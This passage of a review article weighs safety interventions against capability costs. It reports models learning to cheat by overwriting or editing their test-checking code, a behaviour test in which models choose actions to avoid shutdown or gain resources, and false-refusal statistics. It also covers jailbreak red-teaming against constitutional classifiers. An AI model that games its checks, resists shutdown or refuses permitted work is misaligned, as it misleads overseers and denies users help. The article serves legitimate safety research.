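The trait-trained copy was also harder to corrupt. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered the ordinary copy's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained copy's average fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. The team then fine-tuned a trait-trained model on bad medical advice, and it kept more of its good behaviour than a comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the difference could be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the trait training.

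One drawback was that the refusal rate on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Many of those tests involve unsafe requests, so the refusals may often be appropriate. In everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and some of these are probably false refusals. The extra refusals do not explain the safety gains, because the trait-trained copy still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both copies answered.

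### How solid the capability gain is

The table gives the capability scores at the end of training. HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of realistic software engineering tasks.

| Test | Ordinary copy | Trait-trained copy | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
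| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The gains in science and programming are statistically significant, but the other two could easily be chance. These intervals only cover chance variation in the test results. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so nobody can tell how much the scores of two models would differ if both trained on the standard mix with the data in a different order. Replacing 5% of the data raised the programming score by almost a third, which is surprisingly large, and a second pair of runs would be the obvious way to check it.

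If the gain is real, it may have come from the trait-trained copy cheating less during training. Reinforcement learning can reward tricks for passing a programming test without solving the problem, and a model that practises tricks gets less practice at programming. On programming tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, the trait-trained copy scored 0.364 for honest behaviour and the ordinary copy scored 0.145, excluding refusals. But when the team measured misbehaviour on such tasks for a different purpose, the rates were nearly the same, at 47.3% and 49.7%. Neither measurement shows how much either copy cheated during training.

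The copy may also have learned to check its answers. Training for one of the traits rewards a model for making its assumptions, uncertainty and corrections visible, and a model that catches its own mistakes should do better in science and mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but the published results don't include how often either copy corrected itself.

A less interesting explanation is that the new conversations taught useful skills directly. Their domains include formal reasoning, debugging and scientific research, and one of the traits is giving short answers with a lot of practical value. Part of this safety training is close to capability training, as it was under the broad definition of "aligned" that Askell and colleagues used. The model may also have had little left to learn from the last 5% of the standard mix, in which case almost any fresh data would have helped.

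Capability scores for the copy rewarded only for helpfulness could separate these explanations, because it was trained on the same conversations. If it also gained seven points on SWE-Bench Pro, the content of the conversations would be the likely cause, whereas if it gained nothing, the reward for good behaviour would be more likely. But Jagadeesh and colleagues report its scores only on alignment and health tests. Capability scores for the copy trained on health conversations would be nearly as useful, since a model learns little programming from medical advice. For now, the experiment is good evidence that a small amount of this training need not reduce capability, and weaker evidence that it increases capability.

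### When a model learns to cheat

Smaller experiments test the cheating explanation more directly. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) studied it in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but the researchers left a loophole that let the model replace the function by writing its own version. The instructions didn't mention this, yet the model found the loophole within about 100 training steps in every run. After training, it cheated on about 79% of test problems.

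The training method makes this likely. It generates 16 attempts at each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If two attempts solve the problem and two cheat, all four earn the same reward, so training strengthens cheating as much as solving. If some cheat and none solve it, training strengthens only the cheating.

Wong and colleagues tried either subtracting reward from attempts that a detector flagged as cheating or leaving those attempts out of training. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and leaving out flagged attempts reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems honestly than a model trained on the same problems without the loophole, which is a demanding baseline because that model had no opportunity to cheat in this way. The researchers had not expected this result. They suggest that the baseline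 model may have tried to interfere with its tests even without a loophole, or that cheating tends to go with poor reasoning. The difference was statistically significant, but the calculation averaged over three training runs before comparing problems, so it gives little information about how much the runs vary.

A perfect detector was possible only because the researchers had built the loophole. Wong and colleagues also tested imperfect detectors, and real programming performance tended to fall as the detectors became less accurate. A detector that wrongly flags honest solutions either discards good training examples or penalises good code. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the detector, was right only about half the time during training, and the model being trained learned much less programming.

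Whether a model learned to cheat depended on more than the detector's accuracy. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right 80% of the time, and no run with probe-based penalties learned to cheat. One run in three learned to cheat with a detector that was right 90% of the time but made its errors at random.

They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the cheating during training and drops the request afterwards, hoping the model will cheat only when asked. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most.

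In most runs in this study, the model either stayed honest or ended up cheating 40 to 60% of the time, and runs with identical settings sometimes had different outcomes. If OpenAI's training varies similarly, comparing a single pair of runs could be very misleading. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a follow-up with ten runs per setting, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and concluded that no method fully stopped reward hacking without affecting performance.

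Cheating can also replace skills that a model already has. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote its answer in one file and could also edit a second file, which contained the code that checked the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, for instance by changing the checking code to accept any answer. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems, so it can't have solved more than about 4% honestly.

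Khalifa and colleagues then compared several remedies:

- Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero. The model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition.
- Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning let honest performance recover and keep improving.
- A mild instruction not to change the checking code reduced cheating, but honest performance levelled off near 40%.
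- A stricter version of the instruction reduced honest performance to zero.

The instructions and the filter had the same purpose and all made cheating rare, but one of them destroyed the skill that another preserved. The filter's gain of more than 70 points is so large because the baseline had collapsed. A developer whose model cheats only occasionally would gain much less from stopping the cheating.

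Other remedies have left performance roughly unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty for changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but not for changes in its answers. The penalty kept cheating below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%, and honest accuracy was as good or better. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations as it ran. This significantly reduced reward hacking without a correspondingly significant loss of coherence or capability.

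### Rewarding each step of a solution

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and rewarding the final answer then strengthens that reasoning. Process supervision tries to prevent this by giving feedback on each step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that, "at least in the math domain", process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI hoped this would encourage its adoption.

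*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the first model was trained on these labels. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A three-step solution with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.4. The second model learned only from whether final answers were correct.

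To compare them, the team had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. A third method, majority voting, picked the most common answer. The team repeated the comparison on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Step-level reward model | Final-answer reward model | Majority voting |
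|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| Recent exams | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models in this comparison trained on different solutions, and the final-answer model had about ten times as many, so the team ran a controlled version with smaller models. Each reward model trained on the same solutions, and the large step-level model supplied the labels in place of people. Step-level feedback again did better, at every amount of data. Some of its advantage over simple answer checking came from solutions that reached the right answer by luck. A reward model trained on the large model's judgments of whether each solution was sound as a whole did noticeably better than one trained on answer checking, but still worse than the one trained on step-level feedback.

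The gain therefore held against a better baseline, but calling it a negative alignment tax is harder to justify. A commenter on a LessWrong repost of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* pointed out that the experiments measured capability and supported the safety benefit only by analogy. Lightman and colleagues give reasons to expect such a benefit. Step-level feedback rewards reasoning that people endorse and gives a model less opportunity to exploit a faulty measure of success. But they didn't test whether any model behaved more safely. The method also required far more labour, because people had to read the steps, whereas a program can check the final answers in MATH.

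### The rise of final-answer rewards

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not compare how well the reward models would train the model that wrote those solutions. Developers of reasoning models then adopted reinforcement learning on final answers, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as an essential part of training models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers can do this on a huge scale because nobody has to label anything.

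DeepSeek's developers tried step-level reward models for R1 and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. They also found that a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and that retraining the reward model takes extra resources. They did consider such models good at ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

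Scores have since risen far above those of 2023. Lightman and colleagues' 500 test problems became the benchmark MATH500, on which the reasoning model s1.1-32B scored above 90%. Newer models also have better pretraining, and s1.1-32B learned from worked solutions, so these scores don't show that final-answer rewards are better than step-level ones. But a developer today would have to compare process supervision with a much stronger alternative than a reward model that picks from GPT-4's attempts, and the 2023 result doesn't show which would do better.

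Researchers are still working on step-level rewards. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on final outcomes, which give no credit for the correct steps in a failed solution. It describes existing step-level scores as often noisy and proposes a method that penalises errors more precisely.

The earlier paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why final-answer rewards did better in mathematics. In its experiments, final-answer feedback was enough to get correct answers to school mathematics problems and needed less labelling. Step-level feedback, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning itself had to be correct. Uesato and colleagues generally recommend final-answer feedback where a reliable and complete check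 exists, and step-level feedback elsewhere. Programming checks can seem reliable and complete but still be exploitable, since Qwen3-4B learned to get around one in about 100 training steps.

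## Changing the training data: what removal and addition cost

Rewarding honest behaviour or sound reasoning should leave a model at least as capable as before. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, by contrast, is meant to make the model worse at something, so a lower score on a test of virus engineering is the intended result. The downside is any useful ability the model loses along with that knowledge.

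Researchers therefore need to measure two losses against a model trained on the complete data, one in the targeted field and one elsewhere. If a filter lowers the score on a weapons test from 60% to 40% and on a general test from 70% to 69%, the losses are 20 points and 1 point. A small general loss means little on its own, since a filter that removes nothing causes no loss at all. Part of the loss in the targeted field is also unwanted, because a vaccine researcher may need the same facts as someone planning an attack. Unintended losses are most likely in neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology, where a broad average can hide them.

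### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without texts on dual-use biology, which could help with both medicine and weapons. To remove these texts, a filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list that another language model had compiled. A small classifier could then select which flagged documents to remove.

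The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. With the classifier, the filter removed only 5.0% in the final stage, so nearly half of what the stricter version discarded there was text the classifier labeled harmless.

The filtered models scored low on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and several hundred steps are usually enough to undo other safeguards. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search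 tool.

Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but the whole filtering run took a larger share of hardware time. It occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 14% of the roughly 20,000 GPU-hours that *Alignment Pretraining* gives for a training run of this size. The share may be larger because the GPUs stood idle during the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. A developer needs to filter each dataset only once, no matter how many models train on it.

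The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Even without filtering, a model at that level isn't much help with advanced biology. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much a frontier model would lose in areas such as vaccine design, though it is good evidence that the filter preserves general knowledge.

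Anthropic tried something similar with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on complete data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

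$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33 .$$

In testing, the filter caused no significant loss on general exam questions, chemistry and biology questions, prose or code. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some filter settings and losses at others. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance on chemistry and biology.

Describing the drop as a third is fair, but the ordinary model knew so little about weapons that it had fewer than nine points to lose. The differences may also be partly due to chance. When one version of the filter added a second check by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on harmful questions went up slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second check, which had done best on machine-written test documents, worked less well on real ones. That could explain why a filter had no effect, but not why removing weapons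 documents would improve a model's answers to weapons questions. Variation between training runs seems the likelier reason.

Neither experiment measures the value of the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents to reach the same total, and the Anthropic team drew replacements from a larger pool. Both comparisons are therefore compute-matched, but a developer who has already used all the good text available would have no new good text to replace what was removed.

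### Removing single tokens

If an article on a city's history has one paragraph about an epidemic, a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that works on single tokens, so the model can still learn from the rest of the article. The study reports a Pareto improvement over document filtering, meaning that a developer can reduce unwanted capabilities by the same amount with less damage to the others. The advantage grew with model size, and the filter worked even with imperfect labels. Refusal training still worked on the filtered models, so a developer can use it together with token filtering.

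These experiments targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. The DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, reports a 7,000-fold slowdown in computation for models with 1.8 billion parameters, with abilities in related fields preserved. This means the filtered model took 7,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model that is equally bad at medicine.

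If developers scale parameters and training text in equal proportion, each has to shrink by a factor of about 84, the square root of 7,000. The filtered model would then have about as much medical knowledge as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters.

Such ratios sound enormous partly because language models improve slowly as computation grows. Suppose an ordinary model's error on medical text falls with computation $C$ as $L = aC^{-k}$, where $a$ and $k$ are constants. Then

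$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{ordinary}}}\right)^{1/k},$$

where both errors belong to models trained with the same computation. The table uses $k = 0.05$ as an illustrative value.

| Increase in error | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 6.7 times |
| 56% | 7,000 times |

On these assumptions, the filtered model's error on medical text is a little over one and a half times the ordinary model's. As the first row shows, if a filter raised the error on all other text by just 1%, the developer would need about a fifth more computation to make up for it. That much extra computation is expensive for a frontier model, though the 1% rise in error would hardly register on a benchmark.

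The slowdown doesn't measure how much computation an attacker would need, because an attacker can fine-tune the finished model on medical text instead of training a new one. The study tested such fine-tuning separately and found the filtered models robust to it.

The paper also calls filtering a blunt instrument. The classifier identifies tokens by topic, while an ideal filter would remove only those that teach the dangerous skill. When the target is medicine, the model loses knowledge that would help a nurse as well as knowledge that would help a poisoner.

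### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A developer can also keep the text in the training data and control where in the model the knowledge ends up. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version with a model of 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology, including "COVID", "RNA" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into 80 chosen dimensions in each of its first eight layers. They then removed those dimensions.

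To see whether the knowledge would come back easily, they retrained the model on virology text. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was still 0.182 higher than before on texts about biological threats and 0.032 higher on general educational text. In the usual units, this means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability 17% lower on the biological threat texts and 3% lower on the educational text. Twenty tokens can't cover all of virology, so related knowledge must have collected in the same place without being labeled.

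The 0.032 increase in loss is a real drawback. If the loss on both kinds of text started at about 3, which is plausible for a model of this size, the formula above gives a slowdown of roughly 3.3 times on the targeted text and 1.2 times on everything else. This tradeoff is worse than that of the filters, though the loss on the targeted text would have been larger before the retraining.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) changes the procedure in a way that should make it less disruptive. It divides the model's parameters into a set to keep and a set to delete. Training then follows these steps:

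- When the model reads a dangerous text, only the parameters in the second set change.
- When it reads a harmless text, the second set is switched to zero for that step, so the model learns to manage without it.
- After training, the developer sets the second set to zero permanently.

The earlier method blocked the learning signal as it passed backwards through the network, which also altered the updates to parameters unrelated to virology. It also let more of the dangerous knowledge leak into those parameters. The newer method leaves the signal intact and only stops it from updating particular parameters.

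A developer who trains a model this way could keep the complete version for vetted users, such as a public health laboratory, and release the reduced one to everyone else. With data filtering, the developer would need a second training run to produce both versions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an open-weight model, which people can download and modify. A company can put filters around a model it runs itself, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding.

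It also measured the difference. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test, in which the model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It gets the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
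|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only 9.5 of the 57 points the score would otherwise have gained over K3, or a sixth. As Maier observes, 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

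The cut was probably so small for two reasons. Writing an attack mostly requires understanding and writing code, and Moonshot kept the coding data. The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start of training, and facts about viruses are probably easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming.

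It is harder to establish whether the removal reduced the model's abilities elsewhere. K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at ordinary work. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, rose from 13% to 67%. However, K3.1 Pro also had far more reinforcement learning than K3, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the removal. Comparing K3.1 Pro's scores on ordinary coding with those of the version without the removal would show whether the model lost anything there.

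Defenders need much the same skill as attackers, because a security team often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Nobody seems to have measured how much the removal hurt these users. On Moonshot's test, a defender who wants a working demonstration loses as much as an attacker does. The model's ability to find and repair flaws may have declined less, since neither task requires a complete attack. A direct test would give both versions of the model the same vulnerable programs and count the flaws each one finds and correctly repairs.

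K3.1 Pro is still a better tool for defenders than K3. Artificial Analysis scored it at 95% on CyberGym, a security test, compared with 58% for K3. On Artificial Analysis's broader Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 64 and K3 scored 41.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* adds text instead of removing it. The researchers suspected that models behave badly partly because they are trained on so many stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. They generated millions of documents, including news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The baseline was an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

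Each of the behaviour test's 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or get its own way. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added texts chose it 9% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31%.

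The researchers had written the new documents around those same questions, an average of more than 2,800 per question, so the model had in effect been trained for the test. They therefore held out 1,503 other questions, and on these the rate fell from 40% to 6%. This is much better evidence, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, and choosing an answer is very different from acting under pressure. After both models went through identical post-training, their rates on the main set were 34% and 9% with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

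The team also tried adding the texts only near the end of training. The table shows capability after post-training. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | PIQA | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 66% | 53% | 49% |
| AI discussion removed | 83% | 65% | 53% | 48% |
| Good-AI texts throughout | 74% | 55% | 51% | 45% |
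| Good-AI texts in the last tenth | 83% | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| Good-AI texts in a short extra stage | 83% | 63% | 47% | 47% |

*Alignment Pretraining* describes this as a loss of 2 to 4 points and a minimal safety tax. The average loss is small, but the losses are uneven. The model trained with the texts throughout lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. Its PIQA score of 55% is barely better than guessing, because each question has two options. The paper calls MMLU scores largely consistent, but the two late versions lost 6 points on it.

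It isn't clear that the texts caused these losses. The researchers trained each version only once because they couldn't afford repeat runs, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. They suggest that the ordinary data mix was already tuned to several of these tests, so almost any addition would lower the scores. Training another version with 1% neutral machine-written text added to the mix would test this.

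Adding the texts late seems to be the better tradeoff. In one comparison after post-training, models trained with the texts throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models given only the short extra stage. The extra stage used about a tenth as much of the new text and lowered average capability by 2 points, while adding the texts throughout lowered it by 4 to 5. The extra stage can also be applied to an existing model.

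### When harmful text makes safety training easier

The same researchers trained another model with added stories of AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the bad action 51% of the time on the main questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After identical post-training, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model, but still more often than the model trained with good examples.

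They connect this with two 2025 studies, by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, in which including some toxic text in pretraining ultimately led to safer models. The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent bad behaviour clearly before later training can isolate and suppress it. A model trained on very few insults may have no distinct representation of an insult for later training to act on. The good-AI texts fit this explanation, since many of them show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, and they worked better than leaving out text about AI.

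But the effect depends on timing. Some models given the bad-AI stories only late in training remained more misaligned than the baseline, even after post-training. Each version was trained only once, so the improvement in the other model could also be luck. The idea is plausible enough to count against removing all toxic text by default, but not enough to justify adding bad-AI stories to a training set.

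A model can learn to recognise cruelty and then avoid it, because recognising cruelty does no damage. This approach doesn't carry over to weapons, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious is itself dangerous, and the model keeps that knowledge when someone fine-tunes its safeguards away.

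## Refusals and filters on deployed systems

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model makes it unavailable to every user. A developer can instead leave the knowledge in and control which requests the deployed system answers. The drawback users notice most is then false refusals. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for these, gives "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" as an example of a question a model should answer. A harder case is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

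### Tricky prompts and ordinary traffic

Researchers can measure false refusals by writing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or by counting refusals in a sample of real conversations. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the first approach, with 250 safe prompts that share wording or sensitive topics with unsafe ones. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts as a contrast, since a model that never refuses would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

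XSTest is now too easy to separate the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse only 0.4 to 2.8% of its prompts, but 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across all the test prompts, GPT-5 mini's rate was 32.8% when software searched for stock refusal phrases but 20.9% when whole replies were judged, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational tone, the rate was 7.0% with the phrase search and 11.5% when whole replies were judged.

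None of these figures says how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. If a share $q$ of harmless requests are tricky, then

$$\text{false refusal rate} = q\,r_{\text{tricky}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{other}} ,$$

where the two $r$ terms are the refusal rates on tricky and other requests. Suppose a system refuses 30% of tricky requests and no others. If one request in a thousand is tricky, it refuses 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.03% of traffic. For a toxicologist with one tricky request in five, the same system refuses 6%, or 200 times as many.

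Most medical questions aren't tricky. *HealMed* (2026) tested each model on 400 of them in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% (two of 3,600), and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 16, but 14 of those were in Swahili or Zulu, so refusals that are rare overall can still affect mostly one group of users.

Samples of traffic can contain too few false refusals to compare systems. At a rate of 0.03%, 5,000 conversations would contain one or two. People may also stop asking after a refusal, which makes the system look more permissive than it is because their later requests are missing from the sample. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used existing chat logs to estimate how often this happens. Language models are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users do next isolates the effect of the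 refusal. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal caused a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in the share of users who carried on. The others showed no clear effect. In one case users seemed to carry on more after a refusal, but Kireyev traced this to people retrying the request, so continued use isn't always a sign of satisfaction.

### Screening requests and answers

A refusal can come from the model or from a separate filter that screens requests or answers. Benchmarks often combine these in one number. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter caused almost three quarters of those refusals, so retraining the model to refuse less would leave them in place.

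*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. The researchers first wrote a plain-language "constitution" that lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, and the team used them to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

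The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No outside tester found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. Another, covering only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. So most of the improvement came from better methods, and only a little from covering fewer subjects.

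The chemical weapons version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Its false refusals fell very unevenly:

| Material tested | Share the filter blocked |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai traffic | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| Real users' chemistry conversations | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions (graduate level) | 26% |

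(The first and third rows count only refusals beyond those the model already made.) A graduate chemist might therefore find the filter dozens of times as intrusive as the average user does. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers blocked fewer of these exam questions while giving the same protection, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak at chemistry.

Accuracy on harmless material also helps a filter catch attacks. Classifiers trained without the examples written from the permitted half of the constitution caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false refusals. A filter that can't recognise harmless chemistry has to let more of everything through to stay under that limit.

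### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed for filtering by first screening every conversation with a probe of the guarded model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Only conversations that look suspicious go to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores to determine whether to refuse.

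Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag only triggers a second check. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the flagged traffic.

The table compares the designs. A serious breach is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of traffic refused |
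|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new design uses far less computation, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1%. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only a little under a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when the new design is compared with the 2025 design as Cunningham and colleagues re-created it. Two of the intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

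The gain in protection is less certain than the reduction in overhead. The final version had one breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, one would expect 3.7 breaches, but one or none would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. Even so, protection is very unlikely to have become much worse, so the developer reduced the overhead of a safety intervention without giving up the protection it provided.

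### Grading the answer instead of the request

A system that must either comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends, and it can guess badly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, in two wordings. The model gave full instructions when the wording was neutral and refused outright when it was slightly more suspicious.

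Limiting a system to complying or refusing has drawbacks even when its guess about users' intent is good. Suppose 99 of every 100 people who ask a question mean no harm, and 60% of the value of a full answer lies in general information that wouldn't help an attacker. Such a system must either give the attacker the full answer or deny it to the other 99 people. A system that can give just the general information denies those 99 only 40% of the answer's value.

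OpenAI's "safe completions" train the model to find that partial answer. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

$$r = h \cdot s ,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it offers useful alternatives and explains a refusal well. With invented scores for one borderline request, the rewards might be:

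| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the developer multiplies the scores, a safety score of zero always means zero reward. If the developer added them instead, full instructions would earn 1.2, more than the bare refusal's 1.1, and an answer's helpfulness could make up for its danger.

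Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in their type of safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some of which were harmless.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
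| Copy with safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

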